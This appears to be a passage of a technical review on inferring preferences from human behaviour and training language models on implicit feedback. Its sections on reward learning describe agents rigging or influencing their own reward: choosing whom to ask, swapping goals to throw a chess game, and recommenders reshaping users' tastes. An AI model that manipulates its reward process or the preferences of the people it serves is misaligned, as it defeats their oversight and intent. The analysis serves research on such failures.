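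A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 points. A robot that expects this kind of behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 points to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1 point on her own turn, but the robot infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. She therefore loses 0.02 points on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

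In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. An outsider who later saw the record without knowing that she was teaching would wrongly conclude that she was indifferent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A robot using maximum-entropy IRL performed better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that earned the most reward. In one case, the reward-maximising demonstrator went straight to the best place on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The instructive demonstrator also visited another good place. It was an algorithm that took into account how the robot learned, which most users of a real product could not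 do.

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016, tested whether people teach in this way. Their model starts with a person who is just doing a task and follows the noisily rational model. An observer who sees this person's path uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each reward function is. A person who is showing the task chooses a path according to what such an observer would infer from it:

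P(path | R, showing) ∝ P(R | path, observing)^α

Here R is the true reward function, and α sets how strongly the person favours the most informative paths. Teaching by example works similarly. To convey the idea of even numbers, a teacher would do better with 2, 18 and 202 than with 2, 2 and 2, although both sets contain only even numbers.

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who didn't know which goal was correct, did after seeing their path. For two of the goals, one direction of approach made the destination clearer than the others. Out of three trials per goal, people with a partner used the clearer approach 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for people without one. People with a partner also swerved more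 often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

The second experiment, also with 60 people, used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe, with no effect on the score, or dangerous, which took away two points. Participants in the showing group knew that another person would see their path and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own. They walked over a greater variety of safe colours and returned to tiles more often, with an average of 1.38 revisits compared with 0.10 in the other group. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task, learned the true values of the tiles better from the showing group.

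Participants gave up little by teaching in this experiment, because looping over safe tiles lost no points, and the two groups won about the same amount on their own grids. Participants were also told to teach and had a financial incentive to do it well. The results show that people can adapt their behaviour to inform an observer, but not how often they do so unprompted when it would inconvenience them, for example by making them late for work.

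### Mistaking ordinary action for teaching, and the reverse

A robot that knows it is watching a teacher can draw stronger conclusions. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that watches someone walk to infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. If walking on the grass is acceptable, a person who isn't trying to teach splits their walks evenly between grass and pavement, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it's allowed. If it isn't acceptable, both stay on the pavement.

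Suppose the robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is acceptable, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is simply walking, it should still give a one in three chance that the grass is acceptable. If it assumes the person is teaching it, it will be certain that the grass is off limits, which is unjustified if the person was just out for a walk.

To see what these errors cost, suppose the robot must now choose between crossing the grass and going around. Crossing is worth 3 points if it is acceptable and −1 if it isn't, and going around is worth nothing. A robot that assumes ordinary walking will cross whatever it saw, because a one in three chance of 3 points outweighs a two in three chance of losing 1. A robot that assumes teaching will cross only if it saw the person on the grass. Their average payoffs are:

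| | Person walks normally | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes ordinary walking | 1 | 1 |
| Robot assumes teaching | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that when a person and a robot share the same payoff, treating a teacher as an ordinary actor works at least as well as treating an ordinary actor as a teacher. If the robot assumes ordinary action, a teacher does at least as well as an ordinary actor, because otherwise the person would have no reason to teach. If the person is an ordinary actor, a robot that assumes ordinary action does at least as well as one that assumes teaching, because its assumption is correct.

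Assuming ordinary action therefore has the better worst case, but it does not always have the higher average payoff. The theorem compares payoffs, not the losses caused by each mistake. In the grass example, wrongly assuming teaching reduces the payoff from 1 to 0.75, while failing to recognise teaching reduces it from 1.5 to 1. If more than a third of people teach, a robot that assumes teaching gets the higher payoff on average.

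Evidence from real people favours the cautious assumption that they are just doing the task. Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of robot on the paths from the second experiment in *Showing versus Doing*. As the theorem predicts, robots did worse when they wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when they wrongly assumed that people were just doing the task. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did no better than the other robot, although it had done better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

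Part of the explanation may be that people differ in how much they teach. The teaching model fit only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the model of ordinary action did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%. That robot would still have been more accurate than the other one, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways the simulation left out.

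A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately may be worse at inferring their preferences. Milli and Dragan constructed a case in which this occurs because the less accurate model's error happens to offset a wrong assumption about how common each preference is. This is another reason not to take accurate predictions, such as those of taxi routes, as proof that a model has found the right preferences.

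The theorem also assumes that people who adapt their behaviour do at least as well with the actual robot as they would have by acting normally. A user who skips a cat video because of a false belief about the algorithm does not meet this condition. A platform that interprets clicks literally therefore avoids reading too much into ordinary behaviour, but users who try to influence it can still mislead it.

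### Systems that can steer what they learn

A machine that acts while it learns can also change what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns a reward function while trying to maximise it, and defines two properties that such a learning process should have.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the average reward function that it expects to learn. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

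The paper's main example is a child who is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. A child with the banker goal will get 10 points, and a child with the doctor goal will get 1, because success in banking is easier in this example. Whether the child can manipulate the learning process depends on what the parents would say:

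- If the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. But it is not uninfluenceable. When the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
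- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable. The child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

In the riggable case, the child may even accept a sure loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point under either goal. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career.

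Armstrong and colleagues found similar behaviour in a small simulated grid, where an agent could collect money or a stethoscope and lost 0.1 points per step. They defined the correct goal as the one the mother would name. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. Without an answer, its learning process gave equal weight to both goals, so going straight for the money had a nominal value of 4.9 points, although its value under the correct goal was −0.1.

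Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another example from the paper, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. The average goal stays the same, because each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one the agent wants to win. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent makes the swap.

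A recommender system can be in a similar position to the child. Suppose opera lovers are hard to satisfy and baking fans will watch almost any baking show. A system that learns what viewers like from what they watch, and plans for long-term viewing, may gain by turning opera lovers into baking fans. The theory shows that an agent that understands the effects of its actions has this incentive, but not that existing recommenders plan this way. Experiments with language models trained on simulated user approval provide more direct evidence about what training can produce.

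### Predictions that change their own data

A system can influence people without planning to. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In standard machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model, and its performative risk is its average error on those data:

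PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. These can be different models.

One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to a video service. Suppose 60% of a certain group of viewers would choose baking over opera if the service favoured neither. The further the service's prediction of that share is above 50%, the more it promotes baking, and every ten percentage points above 50% raise the actual share by three points. If the service first predicts 60%, then 63% choose baking. After retraining, it predicts 63%, and 63.9% choose baking. With further retraining, the prediction and the actual share both settle at about 64.3%.

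The service's prediction is now exactly right, but about four percentage points of the apparent taste for baking come from the service itself. The latest data show no sign of this. To discover it, the service would have to vary what it promotes and see how viewers respond.

The optimal model differs from the stable one. With squared error as the loss, the service would do best to predict 75%, which would lead 67.5% of viewers to choose baking. The prediction would be too high, but viewers' choices would be easier to predict, so the average loss would fall from about 0.230 to 0.225. Even a system optimised only for accurate predictions can therefore reduce its loss by making people's choices more uniform.

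Retraining does not always converge. Suppose a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and sends everyone down it, which jams the road. After retraining, the app predicts a jam and sends everyone elsewhere, which clears the road again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model and the loss function meets certain conditions. The bound is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ how strongly curved the loss is, and β how quickly its slope can change. They also prove that, under related conditions, stable and optimal models are close together.

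Without those extra conditions, a stable model may be of little value. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models converge on the worst one available, the model with the highest performative risk. Many learning methods also end up at stable models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that an online learning algorithm will converge to performative stability if its average regret, meaning its extra loss per step compared with the best fixed model, shrinks towards zero. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes refinements of retraining, such as slowing it down to prevent large jumps. These help the model to settle, but they do not restore the behaviour that people would have shown without the model.

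The original framework is limited as a model of preferences because it assumes that the data depend only on the model in use. Using the same model in March and in June must therefore produce the same distribution. This fits viewers who watch baking programmes only while the service promotes them, but not viewers who have come to love baking and would keep watching after the promotion stopped.

### Preferences that a system can change

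*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) represents lasting changes in a person's preferences by treating their reward function as part of the state of the world. A system's actions can then change the person's preferences as well as their circumstances. The hard part is deciding which preferences to use when judging the result.

For example, suppose a viewer initially values an evening of opera at 5 points and an evening of baking programmes at 2. After a month of promotion, the viewer values baking at 8 and opera at 1, and watches baking instead of opera. The viewing data are consistent with judging the promotion a failure, because the original preferences value the new evenings at 2 instead of 5, or a success, because the new preferences value them at 8 instead of 1.

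Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, summarise how Carroll and colleagues apply this analysis to existing training methods. IRL favours the early preferences people reveal in demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback favours the later judgements people make after interacting with a system, and recommenders that maximise engagement favour whatever people want at the moment. Developers who think they are only choosing a training method may therefore also be deciding whether a person's earlier or later preferences count.

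Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious criterion: a system may follow a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every relevant reward function. Promoting baking would fail, because the viewer originally preferred an evening of opera. But Kanwal and Tran point out that doing nothing always passes this test, and the criterion would probably lead to inaction in many real situations. A good music teacher might also fail it, if the pupil initially preferred to be left alone.

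### What the proposed remedies assume

One remedy is to learn preferences only from data gathered before deployment. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise a reward that somebody wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent cannot change what was written, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.

For this to work, the earlier behaviour must be a good guide to what people want now, including in situations that did not exist then. It must also be free of influence from earlier systems, which is hard to ensure if people have used recommenders for years. Behaviour that people adapted in anticipation of the new system would be unreliable for the same reason. People also cannot correct a sealed record. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so protecting the process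 from the machine makes it harder for people to fix mistakes.

A second remedy is to estimate what people would have done without the system. In the envelope example, the agent would maximise the reward somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. It could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable in this way, by choosing a default policy and asking what the agent would have learned by following it.

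This requires a reliable model of events that did not happen. A company could instead withhold recommendations from a random group of users and observe what they do, but those users may still hear about programmes from friends who receive recommendations. Someone also has to choose the default policy, and that choice can determine the answer. In the grid simulation, the correct career was the one the mother would name because the default was to go to her. If the default had been to go to the father, the same method would have endorsed his advice.

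A third remedy is to penalise a system for changing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then penalise the recommender for predicted changes that go beyond a set of "safe shifts", such as the changes that would occur without the recommender. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

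The penalty works only if the designers can distinguish a change in preferences from a change in behaviour. A user who starts skipping cat videos to keep them out of the feed still likes cats, but a model that treats every skip as dislike will record a change of taste. The designers also need to measure how large a change in preferences is and decide which changes are safe. If they count as safe only the changes that would have happened anyway, the penalty will apply equally to a service that gets people hooked on gambling and one that helps them to enjoy cooking.

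### Is there a neutral baseline?

Both the counterfactual remedy and the penalty compare the system with a baseline, but it is unclear what baseline would be neutral. A navigation app can list routes by travel time, by distance or in alphabetical order, and each order will lead some drivers to take the river road more often. If the app lists no routes, drivers will rely on road signs, which also influence the routes they take.

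Kanwal and Tran argue that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. They draw on psychology and economics to argue that preferences exist at several levels, from momentary urges to lasting values, and that people partly construct them through interaction. On this view, a system cannot avoid influencing preferences, so its designers have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

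Franklin and colleagues had made a related argument in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). They distinguished permissible preference change from manipulation and emphasised meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone who enrols in a wine course may want to become fussier about wine, while someone who installs a game may not want to become unable to stop playing it, even though both will behave differently afterwards.

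Kanwal and Tran turn meta-preferences into limits on what a system may do. One limit, inner coherence, restricts how much conflict the system may create between a person's levels of preference, such as an urge to keep watching and a commitment to get enough sleep. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person would still support what happened, judging by the preferences they have at the end.

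Reflective endorsement alone would not be enough, because a system could satisfy it by changing people until they approved of what it had done. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs well grounded, which would rule out some of these cases. But their proposal is a mathematical sketch, and someone would still have to decide how much conflict to permit and how to measure it.

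Some comparisons are still meaningful without a neutral baseline. For example, a service can find that one of two designs leads more people to take up habits they had said they wanted to avoid. But this comparison depends on knowing what people said, which passive observation alone would rarely reveal.

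## Training experiments: recorded behaviour as a signal for language models

Researchers have trained language models on several kinds of recorded behaviour, including typed complaints and mouse movements during reading. They mainly wanted to see whether the training improved the models' answers. This is a more modest aim than recovering a person's reward function, and behaviour that reveals preferences only roughly can still help achieve it.

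### From a record to a training pair

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a packing list for a week in Norway, gets a list for summer, and writes "redo this, I'm going in January". To learn from this exchange, a developer must first detect the complaint, and the simplest way is to look for certain words. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) score a user's next message by subtracting a point for words such as "incorrect" or "redo" and adding up to a point for words such as "thanks" or "continue". They shrink the score if the user has changed the subject, because the message is then weaker evidence about the previous answer.

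Hao and colleagues use these scores to choose which of a user's stored preferences to include in the language model's instructions, not to train the model. In tests with simulated users, their system completed about as many tasks as a strong competing method and required less effort from the user. Most other researchers have a language model read the follow-up message, since a model can catch complaints that contain no telltale word.

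The developer then needs two answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. A log seldom contains both, because chatbots usually give one answer at a time. The developer can label the summer list as rejected because of the Norway complaint, but has to get the better list from somewhere else, perhaps by showing a model the complaint and asking it to write one.

Pairs like this can train a reward model. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the predicted reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the noisily rational model for two options, with β set to 1.

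Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly. A language model gives every possible answer a probability. DPO compares these probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and minimises the following loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the reference model. The developer chooses β, which controls how sharply the model learns from each pair. This β is different from the one in the noisily rational model.

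At the start, the two models are identical and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. With β = 0.1, making the January list twice as likely and the summer list half as likely lowers the loss to about 0.626. But the loss would fall just as far if the January list became half as likely and the summer list an eighth as likely. In their study of mouse movements and gaze, Chang and colleagues found that DPO often made both answers less likely, so they added a term that keeps the preferred answer probable.

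When a user edits a draft, the log contains both the original text and the version the user replaced it with. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, inferred users' preferences from their edits and applied them when generating later text, without changing the language model. Their method did better than the methods it was compared with on two interactive tasks. However, GPT-4 played the user in both tasks, and Gao and colleagues left tests with people to future work. Real edits may be harder to interpret. Someone in a hurry might correct a wrong date but leave a clumsy paragraph alone, and the log would not show that they disliked it.

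### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues tested whether mouse movements and gaze reveal which of two answers a reader prefers. Unlike editing, moving a mouse takes no extra effort, because people do it anyway when they read a long answer on a computer. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. At first the study accepted only workers with the site's "master" status, but it later admitted those with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% acceptance rate as well.

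The workers asked about Wikipedia topics that Chang and colleagues chose to be familiar by name but not well known. The answers came from DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Claude Sonnet. In some tasks, workers compared answers from two models side by side. In others, they scored one answer at a time and compared it with the previous one.

Of the 83 workers, 39 fell below a threshold for how much of their gaze landed on the answers or how much of the text they viewed. Chang and colleagues also read the summaries that workers wrote after each task, then removed 24 workers and 9.4% of the tasks. The dataset, IFLLM, has 1,336 question sessions, including 695 side-by-side comparisons. Chang and colleagues give that total for both the original 83 workers and the remaining 59, so it is unclear whether it includes the excluded tasks. Twenty-seven people did 80% of the work.

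The setting was obtrusive. The workers had to agree to the recording, calibrate a webcam, spend at least 90 seconds on each task, and judge each answer before asking the next question. Knowing that they had to judge the answer may have made them read more carefully than someone who only wanted the information, and the minimum time could have lengthened reading that would otherwise have been brief.

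The website recorded the worker's mouse and gaze positions about ten times a second. Chang and colleagues used these positions to calculate features such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far into it they read. They then trained a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which answer the worker had said they preferred from these features and the lengths of the question and answers.

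For comparison, they trained language models to predict the same verdicts from the text alone. They then used each set of predictions to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. Before and after this training, GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers to 300 other questions from 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of predictions | Average gain in score |
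|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse, gaze and text lengths | 64% | 0.19 |
| Mouse and text lengths | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and text lengths | 61% | 0.11 |
| Workers' own verdicts | – | 0.11 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the text alone was nearly useless. Larger text models did no better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 53% without training on the data. Chang and colleagues suggest that the four chatbots seldom made errors that readers unfamiliar with the topic would notice, so little in the text distinguished the better answer.

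The 64% is probably somewhat too high. Chang and colleagues chose features by fitting a forest to all the data and keeping the 50 it relied on most. They then used cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest. The verdicts used for testing had therefore already influenced the choice of features, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without this selection, the accuracy was 61%. Some features also covered the time when workers were recording their verdicts, and the mouse movements made for that purpose would not exist in ordinary use.

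The headline claim that implicit feedback nearly triples the improvement is based on a gain of 0.35 from the predictor that used the mouse without gaze, compared with 0.12 for text. The more accurate predictor, which used both mouse and gaze, produced a gain of 0.19. This is hard to distinguish from the result for text, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.05. Chang and colleagues think that the forest fitted noise in the gaze data, which harmed longer answers in particular.

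Training on the workers' own verdicts led to a gain of only 0.11, less than training on the forest's predictions from mouse activity. Chang and colleagues favour the explanation that the forest attached a confidence to each prediction and the verdicts had none, so the training could not give clear preferences more weight than marginal ones. This is likelier than mouse activity being more informative than a person's stated opinion, because the forest learned from those verdicts.

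The human evaluation covered only one of the eight models, Llama 3.2 3B, and 30 questions. Mechanical Turk workers assessed the model's answers, searching the web to check claims. They gave it higher overall scores after it was trained on the mouse-and-gaze predictions, but not after it was trained on the text-based ones. They did not assess the mouse-only version, which had the largest gain.

The forest can score a new answer only from a recording of somebody reading it, whereas an ordinary reward model needs only the text. Each further round of training would therefore require tracking people again as they read new answers.

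### Learning from complaints in conversation logs

Follow-up messages are easier to collect than gaze, and there are large public collections of them, such as WildChat, which contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In 26.5%, the user tried again and gave feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were renewed attempts with feedback.

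Users seem to complain more often than they praise, perhaps because a complaint can get them a better answer. Wang and colleagues found a less extreme imbalance in WildFeedback, a dataset that other researchers built by having GPT-4 label user satisfaction in WildChat conversations. About 12% of its 88,920 conversations showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction.

Jin and colleagues had a model use the complaints to rewrite the disappointing answers. Each rewrite became the preferred answer and the original became the rejected one. They also had a model summarise each user's past conversations as a "persona", such as someone who likes numbers and concrete evidence, and included it in the training. For each request that drew no feedback, the model wrote 64 answers, and an existing reward model picked the best and the worst for a user with that persona.

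The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on later conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original one, judging how well each suited the user and followed the request. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before this training, 52.0% after training on rewrites guided by feedback, and 51.3% after training with the second method. Ten people, each judging 50 conversation turns, preferred the trained models to the untrained one in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. Like o3, these judges had to guess what the users wanted, because they had not written the requests themselves.

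The users' feedback accounts for only part of this improvement. Jin and colleagues also trained a model on answers written without access to the user's complaint or the answer that prompted it, and that model won 46.3% of its comparisons. Seeing the complaint and the earlier answer therefore added 5.7 of the 19.5 percentage points gained. The rest came from other parts of the training, which included real users' questions and a filter for quality.

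The filter discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Jin and colleagues report a gain of 23.4 points on the user-based test with filtering and only 2.5 without it. Unfiltered feedback included harmful requests and comments that contradicted what the user had asked for earlier. The log supplied questions and suggestions, but the method still needed an existing reward model to determine which suggestions to accept.

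To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama write new answers to go between them. The users had been complaining about ChatGPT's answers, so a complaint that an answer was too long might now follow a short one. Such mismatches would add noise, and results might be better on a model's own conversations.

Training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten people. Jin and colleagues also reported that accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, that experiment used simulated users who pointed out errors in solutions to maths problems, so it is weak evidence about what models can learn from people's ordinary behaviour.

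DRIFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds preference pairs without a reward model. The rejected answer is the one that annoyed the user. The model being trained writes the preferred answer after reading the user's complaint and an instruction to improve, and DRIFT doesn't check that this answer is better. After each round of DPO, the updated model writes new answers for the next round.

Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, first on 491 examples in which a user had gone from dissatisfied to satisfied, and then by applying DRIFT to about 11,000 complaints. They tested the models on WildBench, a benchmark in which language models judge answers to difficult requests from real users. The smaller model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7. The larger model's score rose from 55.1 to 58.4 at best, in a run with only about 4,000 examples.

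On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Judges on such benchmarks often favour long answers, and after a correction for length, the rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. Training on the 491 starting examples alone raised the corrected rate to 42.1%, so the complaints added only 0.6 percentage points. But they accounted for most of the improvement on WildBench.

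DRIFT also did better than SPIN, an older method that treats answers from the log as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. With SPIN, the smaller model's WildBench score fell to 37.9. Wang and colleagues take this as support for learning from dissatisfaction, but the methods differed in both the conversations they used and the direction of training. SPIN trained the model to write more like ChatGPT had in satisfying conversations, while DRIFT trained it to write less like ChatGPT had in disappointing ones. If the newer Qwen models already wrote better answers than the ChatGPT versions in the log, training them away from ChatGPT's answers could have helped whether or not users had disliked those answers.

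Other results are less encouraging. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined WildChat and LMSYS, and tested whether it helps to use the content of a complaint, such as a wish for clarification, as well as the fact that the user was dissatisfied. Using the content helped on the short questions written for MT-Bench, but not on the longer and more complex requests in WildBench. They concluded that such feedback is informative about users but is a noisy training signal.

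The training method may explain the difference from DRIFT. According to Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues trained a model to imitate improved answers but not to avoid the rejected ones. Jin and colleagues found that training on pairs of improved and rejected answers worked better than imitation for both of their methods. The studies also used different models and different ways of selecting data, so this explanation remains tentative. All the researchers agree that complaints cannot be used as training data without further processing.

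### Deciding what a complaint should change

One reason is that a complaint can contain several messages. Suppose a user asks for a summary of photosynthesis in under 100 words and gets 150 words with a factual error. The user replies that the summary is too long, that plants release oxygen and not nitrogen, that a comparison with cooking would help, and that they would like a limerick about cats. The model should learn general lessons from the first two points. It should not learn to compare other topics with cooking, and the limerick has nothing to do with the quality of the summary.

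Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to sort such messages before training on them. Their method, SLIFT, has a language model split each message into parts and compare each part with the original task. A "fix" is something any valid answer would have needed. A "spec" is an optional refinement that suits this case, such as the cooking comparison. Anything else, including new requests and unclear remarks, is "null", and the model being trained does not learn from it.

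SLIFT then trains two small add-ons to the same language model. The first, trained on the fixes, sees the task without the user's feedback and learns to predict the words that the original model would have favoured if it had seen the fixes. The second, trained on the specs, reads the task and the first add-on's answer, and decides whether to keep the answer or suggest a refinement. When Li and colleagues removed the training examples in which the right decision was to keep the answer, accuracy on a test of following instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, apparently because the second add-on had begun suggesting refinements to answers that were already correct.

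Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the parts of feedback in real conversations as fixes, 43% as specs and 38% as null. A method that used every part to change the model's default behaviour would therefore learn mostly from remarks that did not justify such a change. These percentages depend on Qwen3-8B's own judgement of what each task required.

Li and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 real examples and compared them with the same models before this training. For the larger one, Ministral 3 14B, accuracy on the instruction test rose by 3.8 percentage points, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which a language model judges, rose by 2.5 points. On new queries from real users, the gain was only about 1.1 points, as judged by WildReward-8B, a reward model trained on signs of satisfaction in conversations. No people judged the answers in these main comparisons.

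The gains were larger when a language model played the user. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 49.2 to 55.9. Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on having another language model check whether feedback was relevant, specific, informative about what was wrong, and possible to act on. Simulated users gave feedback that met all four criteria in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. The gap hardly narrowed when they compared similar kinds of task. Methods tested only on simulated users, including those of Gao and colleagues and of Hao and colleagues, may therefore work less well with real users.

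### Silence and uneven propensities

A complaint at least shows that something went wrong. Copying or sharing an answer can only show approval, and most answers get neither. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* sets out the difficulty with a simple equation:

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not. T is 1 if the user is in a situation where a satisfied user would copy the answer, and 0 if not. The log records only Y, which is 1 if the user copied the answer. Satisfied users with T = 0 do not copy, so treating a missing copy as disapproval mislabels many satisfied users as dissatisfied.

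The second problem is that propensities differ between kinds of answer. Suppose a chatbot gives recipes and film recommendations, and each kind of answer satisfies 60% of users. Satisfied users copy a recipe half the time but a film recommendation only a tenth of the time, and nobody copies an answer they dislike. The log will show copy rates of 30% for recipes and 6% for films. Dividing each rate by its propensity recovers the true figures:

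- Recipes: 30% ÷ 0.5 = 60%
- Film recommendations: 6% ÷ 0.1 = 60%

The share of uncopied answers that users liked differs between recipes and film recommendations. Out of 100 recipes, users leave 70 uncopied, and 30 of those satisfied them (43%). Out of 100 film recommendations, they leave 94 uncopied, and 54 of those satisfied them (57%). A simpler correction that assumes a constant share, as many existing methods for learning without negative examples do, therefore fails here.

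Dividing by a small propensity also magnifies chance variation. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the 95% interval for satisfaction would run from about 54% to 66% for recipes, but from about 45% to 75% for films.

The example works because it states the propensities, which a real log does not contain. A copy rate of 6% could mean that 60% of users were satisfied and 10% of those made a copy, or that 10% were satisfied and 60% of those did. More data would not separate the two explanations, because this is an identifiability problem. If an analyst assumed a propensity of 20% for films instead of 10%, the corrected satisfaction would be 30%, and the chatbot would appear much worse at films than at recipes.

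Propensities also vary with the person. An office worker may paste answers into reports all day, while a teenager chatting about films may never copy anything. They probably also ask different questions and like different answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a related problem with datasets in which the same people write the questions and judge the answers. Medical experts tend to ask about specialised topics, and to get and prefer answers full of technical terms. A reward model trained on their verdicts could learn to score technical answers higher in general, even though other readers might not understand them. Similarly, a high copy rate for technical answers might reflect who asked for them.

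A company could estimate propensities by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied and checking which of them had copied the answer. But few users volunteer explicit feedback, and those who reply may copy more or less often than those who don't.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes ImplicitRM, which estimates satisfaction and propensity together from the text of questions and answers. For each uncopied answer, it calculates the probability that the user liked it anyway, then uses these probabilities to improve both estimates, and repeats. The resulting training objective is provably unbiased if the calculated probabilities are correct. This condition is demanding because satisfaction and propensity play identical roles in the equation above. A model that swapped them would fit the copies equally well, so telling them apart requires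 information besides the copies. In the main experiments, ImplicitRM started from a language model already trained as a reward model, which may have helped.

The tests used simulated reactions instead of real copying. The researchers took three datasets with explicit ratings, simulated which satisfied users would react, and hid the other ratings during training. They could then compare the predictions with the original ratings, so this part of the evaluation needed no judge. On the UltraFeedback dataset, ImplicitRM explained 52% of the variation in ratings, compared with 48% for the best rival method and 15% for a model that treated silence as disapproval. It beat the best rival by a similarly modest margin on the other two datasets.

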